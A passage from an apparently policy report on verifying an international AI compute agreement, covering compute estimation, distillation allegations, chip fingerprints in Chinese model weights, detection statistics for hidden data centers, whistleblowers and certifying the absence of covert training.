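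| Source of error | Could be too high or too low by a factor of |
|---|---|
| The older model's compute | 1.5 |
| Matching the two models' abilities by test scores | 2 |
| Average progress in algorithms over the year | 2 |
| This developer's efficiency compared with the average | 3 |
| **All four combined** | **4.6** |

The combined figure assumes that the errors are independent and so partly cancel out. Because the errors multiply, the calculation adds the squares of their logarithms and takes the square root. If all four errors were in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 18.

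A factor of 4.6 gives a range from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the company declared 10²⁶ FLOP, that would fall within the range, even though the best estimate is more than three times higher. If it had also secretly used the reference cluster, the true total would be 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range too, so the inspectors could not tell an honest company from a cheating one. They could reasonably challenge a declaration of 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the method useful for catching gross understatement.

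### Efficiency, reinforcement learning and time to answer

The largest error in the table comes from uncertainty about the developer's efficiency. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with public weights in July 2026, shows how much a model's design can matter. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. It divides much of the network into 896 "experts" and sends each token to 16 of them. An inspector who assumed that K3 used every weight for each token would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 27.

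Moonshot also puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. This is close to the average rate of threefold per year, but some developers will improve faster or slower than average. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that efficiency is much more central to the work of Chinese developers than of American ones, largely because they have fewer chips. Export controls therefore make Chinese companies more likely both to attract suspicion and to have an innocent explanation.

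Reinforcement learning adds compute that is hard to estimate from the finished model. The usual rule of six FLOP per active weight per token covers the text a model trains on but leaves out the attempts that the model generated and the grader rejected. The weights do not record the number of rejected attempts. Generating attempts can take most of the compute, as it did in INTELLECT-2.

A model can also do better on a test by using more compute to answer. K3 worked for up to 24 hours on improving pieces of chip software, and in another test worked alone for 48 hours to design a small chip. Its results in both tests depended on its training and on how long it worked. To compare two models' training, inspectors would have to give them the same tools and the same amount of compute for each problem. Even then, one developer may have trained its model to make better use of long runs.

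### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can gain some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training, so an inspector who estimates compute from the student's scores is partly measuring the compute another company used to train the teacher.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Chan adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar campaigns, which also used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from.

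This takes very little compute. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. Training a model of K3's size on that text once would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the reference cluster's run.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier answered a similar charge about its R1 model, telling the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might contain some AI-written text. The accusations rest mainly on account records held only by the accusers, who compete with the companies they accuse. An inspectorate would need to see those records before accepting or rejecting distillation as an explanation.

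It is also unclear how much of the accused companies' progress came from distillation. Chan considers the campaigns serious but argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese developers' published research contains genuine innovations. A crackdown might help settle this, since developers that depended on distillation should fall behind once they lose access to the models they were distilling. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. But he also names export controls as a cause, so a growing lag would not show how much distillation had contributed.

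Distillation could also give a state a cover story for a secret training run. The state could secretly train a large teacher model, use it to train a smaller declared model, and attribute the smaller model's ability to a foreign teacher. The declared run would be genuine and every figure about it correct, so inspectors would have to ask which model produced the training data and check the answer with that model's provider.

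### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and said it had trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per hour. Many people doubted this. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not discuss because of export controls. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s.

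The figures that DeepSeek gave are at least consistent with one another. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

H800s at peak 16-bit speed could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.8 million chip-hours, so the run needed 33 percent utilization, which is ordinary. Anyone can count the weights in a published model, but the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own figure. A developer that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion would pass this test.

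An inspector who estimated V3's training compute from its ability would have had reason to suspect cheating. V3 scored at least as well on most tests as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Allowing for five months of progress at the usual rate, the inspector would have expected V3 to take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times what DeepSeek reported. Dividing by 4.6 gives the bottom of the range, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still above the reported figure.

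An inspector would therefore have challenged a declaration that was probably honest. DeepSeek had published a detailed account of its methods, which explain much of the saving in compute. One of them was to use only a small fraction of the model's weights for each token. In such a case, an inspector would do well to ask for the training records, because the gap in compute alone could not show whether DeepSeek was hiding anything.

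The two sides were also partly arguing about different quantities. DeepSeek's cost figure covered V3's training and explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, while Wang was talking about every chip the company had. DeepSeek could have owned 50,000 chips and still trained V3 on 2,048 of them. An agreement would have to state whether failed runs and experiments count toward a model's declared compute, or the same argument would recur with each surprising release.

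### Traces of the chips in published weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors may be able to tell what kind of chip the model was trained on. The former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined Chinese models for signs of two generations of Nvidia chip in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 12, 2026). The older generation, Hopper, includes the H100, H200 and H800. The newer one, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Exporters need a US license to send Blackwell chips to China, and there are no reports that anyone has received one.

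The method depends on how software sets up a model before training:

1. PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models, fills the model with numbers that look random. A starting number called the seed determines all of them.
2. The chip divides this work among many parallel threads. It uses 2,048 threads for each of its processor cores, so a chip with more cores uses more threads.
3. Each thread fills one position, then skips ahead to its next one. The number of threads therefore determines where each random number ends up.
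4. Training changes most of the weights, but a few keep almost exactly their starting values. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the example of weights reserved for words that the model never saw in training. Many others keep a faint relationship to their starting values.
5. The researcher tries different seeds and thread counts, keeps the combination that best reproduces these traces, and tests it on weights left out of the search.

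Hopper chips have 132 cores and use 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores. The GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296 threads. In simplified form, a Hopper chip fills the first 270,336 positions with one number from each thread, then starts again with the first thread, so position 300,000 receives the second number from thread 29,664. On a GB200, the same position receives the first number from thread 300,000.

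DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. In a search that large, the best match produced by luck alone should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

| Company | Latest model listed as matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell | Blackwell chip |
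|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

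K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on non-Nvidia chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in the model.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it cannot distinguish between Hopper chips, so it could not have shown whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s or on banned H100s.

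DePue then tried to recreate the starting weights on real chips. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that a B300 closely reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from K3.

The only alternative DePue identified is AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts. It can produce the same layouts if some of its cores are switched off. But the two companies' chips sometimes round a calculation differently, and V4-Flash contained 377 values where this difference should show. Nvidia's rounding matched 363 of them and AMD's matched none. This test did not settle which chip the other five models used, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an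 unusual way.

### From starting weights to a training run

A developer can create a model's starting weights on one kind of chip and train the model on another. A model can also have a mixed history. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code dates from Moonshot's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. The 24 known cases suggest that developers usually use the same kind of chip for both steps, but those developers had disclosed their hardware. A developer that wanted to mislead inspectors might behave differently and, now that the method is public, could also avoid leaving the trace.

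DePue's results support the claim that both Moonshot and DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but the traces don't show where the chips were or who owned them. The companies could have rented them legally in Southeast Asia or used smuggled ones. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that US officials had already alleged both purchase and rental in Moonshot's case. For DeepSeek, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) recounts a December 2025 report by The Information that the company built its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not comment, and Nvidia said the story "seems far-fetched".

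The traces also don't show how many chips a developer used. DePue instead estimated this from each model's size and training data, assuming 35 percent utilization and, for most models, a run of two to three months. For V3 this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For K3 it gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, with a range from 1,000 to 8,000. Antipov, writing four days after publication, estimates about 4,500, and about 12,000 for five runs together. DePue has little confidence in any of these numbers. At 2.53 H100-equivalents (H100e) per chip, 12,000 Blackwells would be about 30,000 H100e, less than a third of the reference cluster.

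Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong. Owen points out that TechCrunch went further than the study by describing the models as trained on the restricted chips, which DePue inferred but did not prove. DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings as of November 16.

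Under an agreement, this method would be most useful for checking declarations. A developer could declare the seed, software and chip type for each model, and inspectors could recreate some of the starting weights on a chip of that type. A mismatch would show that the declaration was wrong about how the model began and would justify asking for the rest of the training records.

### Models that nobody releases

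If a state keeps a secretly trained model to itself, inspectors have no scores or weights to examine and can look only for the model's effects. Those effects would stand out only if the model could do something that other models available to the state could not. The reference cluster's run is about a third the size of Astra's, so the resulting model might well resemble ones the state could already rent or download.

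Running the model would also require far fewer chips than training it. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model like K3. Running 10,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 10 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s (1 percent of the reference cluster) could supply that.

**Cyber operations** are probably the most visible use, because the victims keep evidence. A hidden model might let a state exploit many previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, or attack more networks at once than its known teams could handle. But investigators would have to work out which state was responsible, and that state could have achieved the same results by hiring more people, buying the flaws from private dealers, or adapting a public model.

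**Military systems** provide less evidence because states already keep their planning software and weapons secret. A captured drone or computer might contain a model's weights, which analysts could examine for the same traces they look for in a published model. However, a model that fits in a drone is small, and even if the state had distilled it from a large secret model, its weights might contain no sign of the larger model's training.

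**Unexplained research results** would be easier to investigate. If an institute with little declared compute published a series of difficult proofs or chip designs, inspectors could give the same problems to the best models available to them. If those models failed, the inspectors could ask to see the institute's drafts and interview its researchers. A human team that had done the work itself could show how. However, a state hiding a model has little reason to publish what the model discovers.

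A sudden drop in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Inspectors could watch for well-known AI researchers who stop publishing or leave their companies without announcing a new job. This would be weaker evidence than it was in 1942, because AI companies keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

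## Combining indicators and following them up

Hidden clusters are rare, so most of the sites that any one indicator flags will be innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, which is probably too low, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines add many more large loads. Suppose inspectors have 2,000 candidate sites, one of which hides the reference cluster, and a test that catches 90 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones. It flags about 100 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is the hidden one is:

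0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 percent

More tests help a great deal if their errors are independent. A hidden site fails each test 90 percent of the time and an innocent site 5 percent of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds that a site is hidden by 18. Those odds start at 1 to 1,999 and reach 5,832 to 1,999 after three failures, which is a probability of about 75 percent.

| Rule for flagging a site | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | Chance of flagging the hidden site |
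|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 100 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Fails both of two tests | 5 | 14% | 81% |
| Fails all of three tests | 0.25 on average | 75% | 73% |
| Fails at least two of three tests | 14 or 15 | 6% | 97% |

Requiring all three failures gives the strongest case against a site but misses the hidden site more than a quarter of the time. If inspectors can make 15 or 16 visits, they should use the last rule, even though they will find nothing on nearly all of those visits.

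### One cover story against several tests

The 75 percent figure holds only if innocent sites fail the tests for unrelated reasons. Suppose the three tests are a thermal image, a steady load on the grid and an order for large transformers. A smelter missing from the inspectors' records could fail all three, because each indirectly measures the site's power use. If only 1 percent of innocent sites, or 20 of them, fail all three for a shared reason, the figure drops to about 3.5 percent.

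Dependence between the tests also helps a state that is cheating. If each of the three tests misses 10 percent of hidden sites, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same site one time in a thousand. But a state that puts its cluster next to a real smelter can use the smelter to explain the heat, the load and the transformers. If all three tests miss the same 10 percent of hidden sites, combining them still misses 10 percent, a hundred times as many.

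Real measurements show this kind of dependence. Parshall counted how often the power use of neighboring buildings at Caltech jumped within two seconds of each other. He found 1,773 coincidences in a week, compared with the roughly 995 expected if the buildings were independent. He warns that accumulating evidence over many hours reduces false alarms only if the false alarms are independent and inspectors know how often they occur. His data established neither condition.

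Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the signal itself is ambiguous. Kimpson and colleagues show that different computing jobs can produce identical power traces, so a second power meter can't resolve the ambiguity. Physical detection methods also tend to fail at the same site size. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as only partly effective against a deliberately hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective against one of 10,000.

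Wasil and colleagues compare a set of detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses, so inspectors should pick methods that a state would have to defeat in different ways. A state could claim that a data center's heat comes from a smelter, but that wouldn't account for 300,000 optical transceivers or stop a technician from talking. Avoiding one method can also expose the state to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds underwater to escape satellites and then has to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there.

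### From a first sign to a visit

An inspectorate could work through the following steps:

1. Map every path by which the state could reach a large training run, much as the IAEA's path analysis does for a bomb.
2. List the indicators on each path, and note which of them a single cover story could explain.
3. Cross-check sources that different parties control, such as a foreign supplier's sales records and the state's own grid data.
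4. Ask the state to explain what doesn't fit.
5. Request access to the site if the explanation fails or can't be checked from outside.
6. Inspect, and compare what is there with what the state said.

Later steps require more resources than early ones, so most candidates should be ruled out before anyone requests a visit. Asking the state for an explanation is useful even if it lies, because its answer commits it to claims that inspectors can test. Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission of experts from all parties to deal with such questions promptly.

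They also suggest that if the answers remain unclear, inspectors could concentrate on the suspect company or site, then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, and in extreme cases demand that the state switch off its declared clusters during the investigation. The other parties could impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state could not build up a large violation out of many doubtful small ones. If a company is responsible, its government's failure to report the violation first suggests that the government was involved, because it should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do.

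### Which evidence covers which route

In this matrix, "strong" means the evidence would probably expose the reference cluster or lead inspectors to it, "weak" means it would need support from other evidence, and "blind" means it would show little or nothing. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence for each indicator, since nobody has tested them against a real hidden cluster.

| Route | Chip records | Purchases and payments | Satellites | Grid data | Monitoring at declared sites | People |
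|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled or old chips | Weak | Strong for imports | Blind | Blind | Blind | Strong |
| Clusters rented abroad | Blind | Weak | Blind | Blind | Strong if the host allows it | Weak |
| Undeclared training in a declared data center | Blind | Blind | Blind | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Many small sites | Strong | Weak | Blind | Weak | Blind | Weak |
| One underground, military or disguised site | Strong | Strong | Strong during construction, weak later | Strong if the data are honest | Blind | Strong |
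| One underwater site | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Blind | Strong |

The strong ratings for chip records assume a far more accurate ledger than anyone has today. The strong ratings for monitoring assume that engineers finish the network taps and other equipment now in development. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated is closer to ready, but reinforcement learning would make it less effective. The finished model would be weak evidence in every row, and no evidence if the state kept it secret.

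A cheating state would look for the row with the fewest strong entries. At present, that row is a rented cluster in a country that refuses inspectors, where every entry is weak or blind. States can also combine routes, for example by filling an underground site with smuggled chips. This creates more obstacles for investigators but also more sources of evidence, because the smugglers and the builders could each reveal the project.

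### Staff, contractors and defectors

Human sources are the only kind of evidence that can help in every row of the table. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work, and treat each as a separate layer of verification that could in principle check all four subgoals without new technology.

We can roughly estimate how many people would know about a hidden project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors, while Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would use as few people as it could. The first row of this table is based on the GPT-4 figures, and the others are rough guesses for the reference cluster at a single new site.

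| Group | Approximate number | What they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100 to 300 | That the training run exists |
| Officials and senior managers | 10 to 30 | That the state has not declared it |
| Technicians, cooling staff and guards | 50 to 150 | Where the chips are |
| Builders and electricians | 500 to 2,000 | The size of the building and its power supply |
| Suppliers, finance and legal staff | 50 to 200 | Who bought what, and for which address |

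This gives between about 700 and 2,700 people, most of whom would see only part of the project. Undeclared training inside a declared data center needs no builders or new suppliers, so it would involve perhaps 160 to 480 people, but inspectors would already be meeting some of them.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends as much on the loyalty of the people who understand it as on how many of them there are. If 200 people understood the violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be 18 percent. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, since fear of punishment would keep many of them quiet at once. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear. Baker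 and colleagues' view seems the safer assumption about a state that can vet and watch its staff.

Automation is also reducing the number of people a project needs. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, so a secret team in late 2026 could be smaller than the contributor lists suggest. Construction and repairs are harder to automate. At Parshall's rate of one hands-on repair per year for every 16 chips, the reference cluster would need about 17 repairs a day.

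A whistleblower program has to protect people whose phones and computers the state may control. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, with every visit the same length so that nobody can tell who talked. Employees could use these visits to check the parts of the declaration that cover their own work. Financial rewards may also help. Wasil and colleagues describe an American program that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million under that program.

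Inspectors would have to check tips as carefully as any other evidence. According to Parshall's figures, the Spanish utility Endesa carried out 17,500 inspections in 2024 based on tips from the public and confirmed just over 3,500 cases. That is a success rate of about 20 percent, only slightly higher than the 17 percent for all its inspections.

Several human sources can also share the same error. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. Most of the detail came from one defector, who later admitted inventing it, and searchers found no such laboratories after the invasion.

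*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more important. It predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation. It acknowledges that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make recruiting human sources more dangerous.

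### Inspecting a suspected site

On arrival, inspectors should first record evidence that could disappear. They would read the meters on the incoming power lines, take thermal images of the cooling equipment, and watch the exits for trucks. Then they would trace the power cables, compare the floor plan with the outside of the building, count racks, and open a random sample of servers. Thousands of racks joined by fast optical links would suggest AI training rather than cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors would also seal the job logs and storage drives before anyone could erase them, and interview the staff separately.

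The operator can switch the chips off within minutes, but moving them takes days. If two people need 20 minutes to remove a server, 50 pairs working around the clock would need about 83 hours to remove the reference cluster's 12,500 servers. Wheeling out whole racks might cut this to a day or two. A chemical weapons challenge inspection team may have to wait 108 hours, and a similar delay here would give the operator time to empty the building. Monitoring the exits from the start therefore matters more than reaching the server hall quickly.

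The state would still have to explain an empty hall with transformers and cooling for 150 MW. If the site's load dropped by 130 MW within hours of the inspectors' request, the grid operator's records and any satellite images from that day should show it. None of this would reveal what the chips had been doing, and the state could resume the training run elsewhere from the last saved copy of the model.

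According to Parshall, a visit to the right site can fail because the operator powers down, moves or disguises the chips, or because the inspectors miss them. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. If visits succeeded three times out of four, the 97 percent chance of flagging the hidden site would become a 73 percent chance of finding it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors permanently alongside lab and data-center staff, where they could question employees and examine hardware. It argues that this would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The argument is persuasive for declared sites, but inspectors cannot be stationed at a site that nobody has found.

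### Refusals and false accusations

A state may refuse a visit because it is guilty or because it has other secrets to protect. Suppose a site has failed two independent tests, which makes it 14 percent likely to be the hidden data center. If guilty states refuse 90 percent of the time and innocent ones 20 percent, a refusal raises that probability to only about 42 percent. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, so that the other parties could respond without first proving what was inside.

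The penalty for refusing also determines how good detection has to be. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational state cheats when:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a state would gain as much from a secret model as it would lose from the full penalty, inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of detecting the model to deter cheating. But if the state can block the inspection and suffer only a quarter of the penalty, they need at least an 80 percent chance.

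False accusations also do harm. At $1.95 per chip-hour, shutting down an innocent data center with a million H100s would waste about $47 million of computing a day. An inspection could also expose military or commercial secrets. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that these problems make one another worse. Each additional assurance may reveal something valuable, measures to protect that information leave some doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more assurance.

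A yearly quota of visits that require no accusation would make inspections less politically contentious. Sixteen visits would cover the list of sites that fail at least two of three independent tests. If 20 innocent sites shared a reason to fail all three, the list would grow to about 35, which is still manageable. But the quota would not help find a hidden site whose cover story is good enough to pass the tests, because that site would never be on the list.

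## Whether the absence of hidden compute can be certified

Suppose inspectors have worked in a state for a year, followed up every lead and found nothing. The other parties will want to know how far they can rely on this result. The inspectorate could make any of three statements that sound alike but need very different evidence.

| Statement | What would support it | Can inspectors support it? |
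|---|---|---|
| No hidden compute exists | A search of every building, mine, ship and foreign data center the state could use | No |
| Inspectors found no hidden compute | An honest record of the search | Yes, but it means little unless the parties know how good the search was |
| No hidden cluster above a stated size ran for longer than a stated time | A known chance of detecting such a cluster | Yes, at a stated level of confidence |

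Inspectors cannot certify that a country has no hidden compute at all, because even a very small cluster can be a violation. Under MIRI's draft treaty, 17 unregistered H100s in a basement would count, and no inspectorate can search every basement.

The IAEA's significant quantities and detection times are also limits on size and time. Its broader conclusion has no such limits, but the IAEA gives no probability that it is wrong.

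### What clean inspections can rule out

The arithmetic for random checks of an operator's records also applies to random site visits. If 1 percent of the sites on a list are hidden clusters, the chance that 300 visits find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if 300 visits find nothing, inspectors can conclude, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that at most about 1 percent of the sites are hidden clusters. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of visits, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 visits. Both figures assume that inspectors recognize every hidden cluster they visit. If they miss one in four, the limit after 300 visits is 1.3 percent.

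Even one percent of sites can hold a lot of hidden compute. On a list of 2,000 large sites, up to 18 hidden ones could remain after 300 clean visits, and each could hold a reference cluster. If there were only one hidden site, the inspectors would have had a 15 percent chance of visiting it, and they would need 1,900 visits to raise that to 95 percent. Random sampling is good at catching common violations, such as false entries scattered through a log, but it can easily miss a single large one. Inspectors looking for one cluster therefore have to choose most of their visits based on the indicators.

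A site missing from the list never comes up in the sample at all:

chance of finding a site = chance that it is on the list × chance of finding it if it is

If the list of addresses has an 80 percent chance of including a hidden site, inspectors who visited every address and never made a mistake would still find the site only 80 percent of the time, and visiting the same addresses again would not raise that figure.

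Inspectors could estimate how many sites they have missed by compiling two lists separately, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose satellite analysts find 400 large sites, grid analysts find 350, and 280 sites are on both lists. The grid analysts found 70 percent of the satellite sites, so they probably found about 70 percent of all sites, which makes about 500 in total. The two lists together contain 470, so about 30 sites are on neither. This method works much less well for sites that are deliberately hidden, because a state that hides a site from satellites will probably hide it from the grid data too, and then the true number is higher than the estimate.

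A member state could test the searchers more directly by withholding the addresses of a few real data centers and seeing how many they find. This would at least measure how well they find sites that nobody has disguised.

Once the parties know the chance of detection, d, they can work out what a clean search should do to their suspicions. If a government starts out thinking there is a probability p that a hidden cluster exists, then after a search that finds nothing it should think:

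p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Chance that the search would have found the cluster | Remaining suspicion, starting from 20% | Remaining suspicion, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 73% | 6% | 21% |
| 97% | 0.7% | 3% |

The 73 percent figure is the earlier estimate for a search that flags sites failing two of three independent tests and then visits them. A trusting government and a suspicious one can reasonably disagree about whether the same result is good enough. An inspectorate should therefore publish its estimate of d and let each government estimate p for itself.

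### Adding a size and a duration

The chance of detection depends on how big the cluster is and how long it runs. If inspectors have a chance m of finding a cluster of a given size in any one month, their chance of finding it within t months is:

1 − (1 − m)ᵗ

If m is 20 percent for the reference cluster, inspectors would have a 49 percent chance of finding it during its 90-day run and a 96 percent chance within 14 months. They could certify with reasonable confidence that no such cluster had run for 14 months, but they could not rule out a completed 90-day run with the same confidence. To reach 95 percent confidence within 90 days, they would need a monthly detection chance of 63 percent.

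A long search may add less confidence than this calculation implies. The calculation treats each month as an independent chance of detection, but a cover story that satisfies inspectors in January will probably satisfy them in February.

A useful certificate would give a size in H100-equivalents, a duration, the dates covered and a confidence level. It would also list what the inspectors could not check, such as closed military rooms or rented clusters in countries outside the agreement. The confidence level could vary with size, perhaps 95 percent for 100,000 chips and 40 percent for 5,000.

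A certificate also needs a limit on how much compute could be hidden at declared sites. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how AI companies divide their computing between research and other work. They argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Six percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.2 million, or twelve reference clusters. A certificate that covered only undeclared buildings could leave out this larger uncertainty, although the audits were not designed to verify a treaty and an error in sorting work is not the same as a secret training run.

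### The AI 2040 model of covert projects

The most developed public attempt to quantify hidden compute comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. They make AI research public, move nearly all AI chips into inspected data centers, and delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

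Its supplement on covert AI projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. This is according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up by co-author Thomas Larsen. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range equals 200,000 to 2.8 million of them, or two to 28 reference clusters. The median was 1.5 million, which does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

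The estimate covers the chips China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American officials might have strong suspicions well before that point, so the number China could take unnoticed is smaller.

The model's percentages depend on the world's stock growing about tenfold by 2029, to 200 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have already been smuggled into China. The model's range may look low beside that figure, which is about 3 percent of today's world stock but would be only 0.3 percent of 200 million. If a deal came sooner, chips already missing from the records would make up a larger share.

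Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains where the other 98.5 percent would be. Most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, similarly estimates in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. The scenario also tests a worst case, a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, as the website Algorism notes. Such a site would suit a secret project because the dam could supply electricity and cold water without the usual grid connection or cooling towers.

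The Plan A team expects a covert project to fall behind even if nobody finds it. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member explains that the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and that monitoring of legal AI systems would make it hard to use them secretly for research. The team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project would reach AI as good as top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

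Larsen's estimate of how compute affects the speed of progress shows roughly how the delay arises. He thinks that ten times less compute would make the final acceleration of AI research go about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds between factors of ten, then:

slowdown with 30 times less compute = 6^log₁₀(30) ≈ 14

The covert project would need about 14 years to make the progress a leading company would have made in one, with a range of 6 to 22 years across Larsen's interval. This fits Astral Codex Ten's report that the hidden project would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. At the low end, however, a project that started in 2029 would finish in 2035, well before the scenario's deadline. Larsen acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" and says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

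### Would a hidden project really fall behind?

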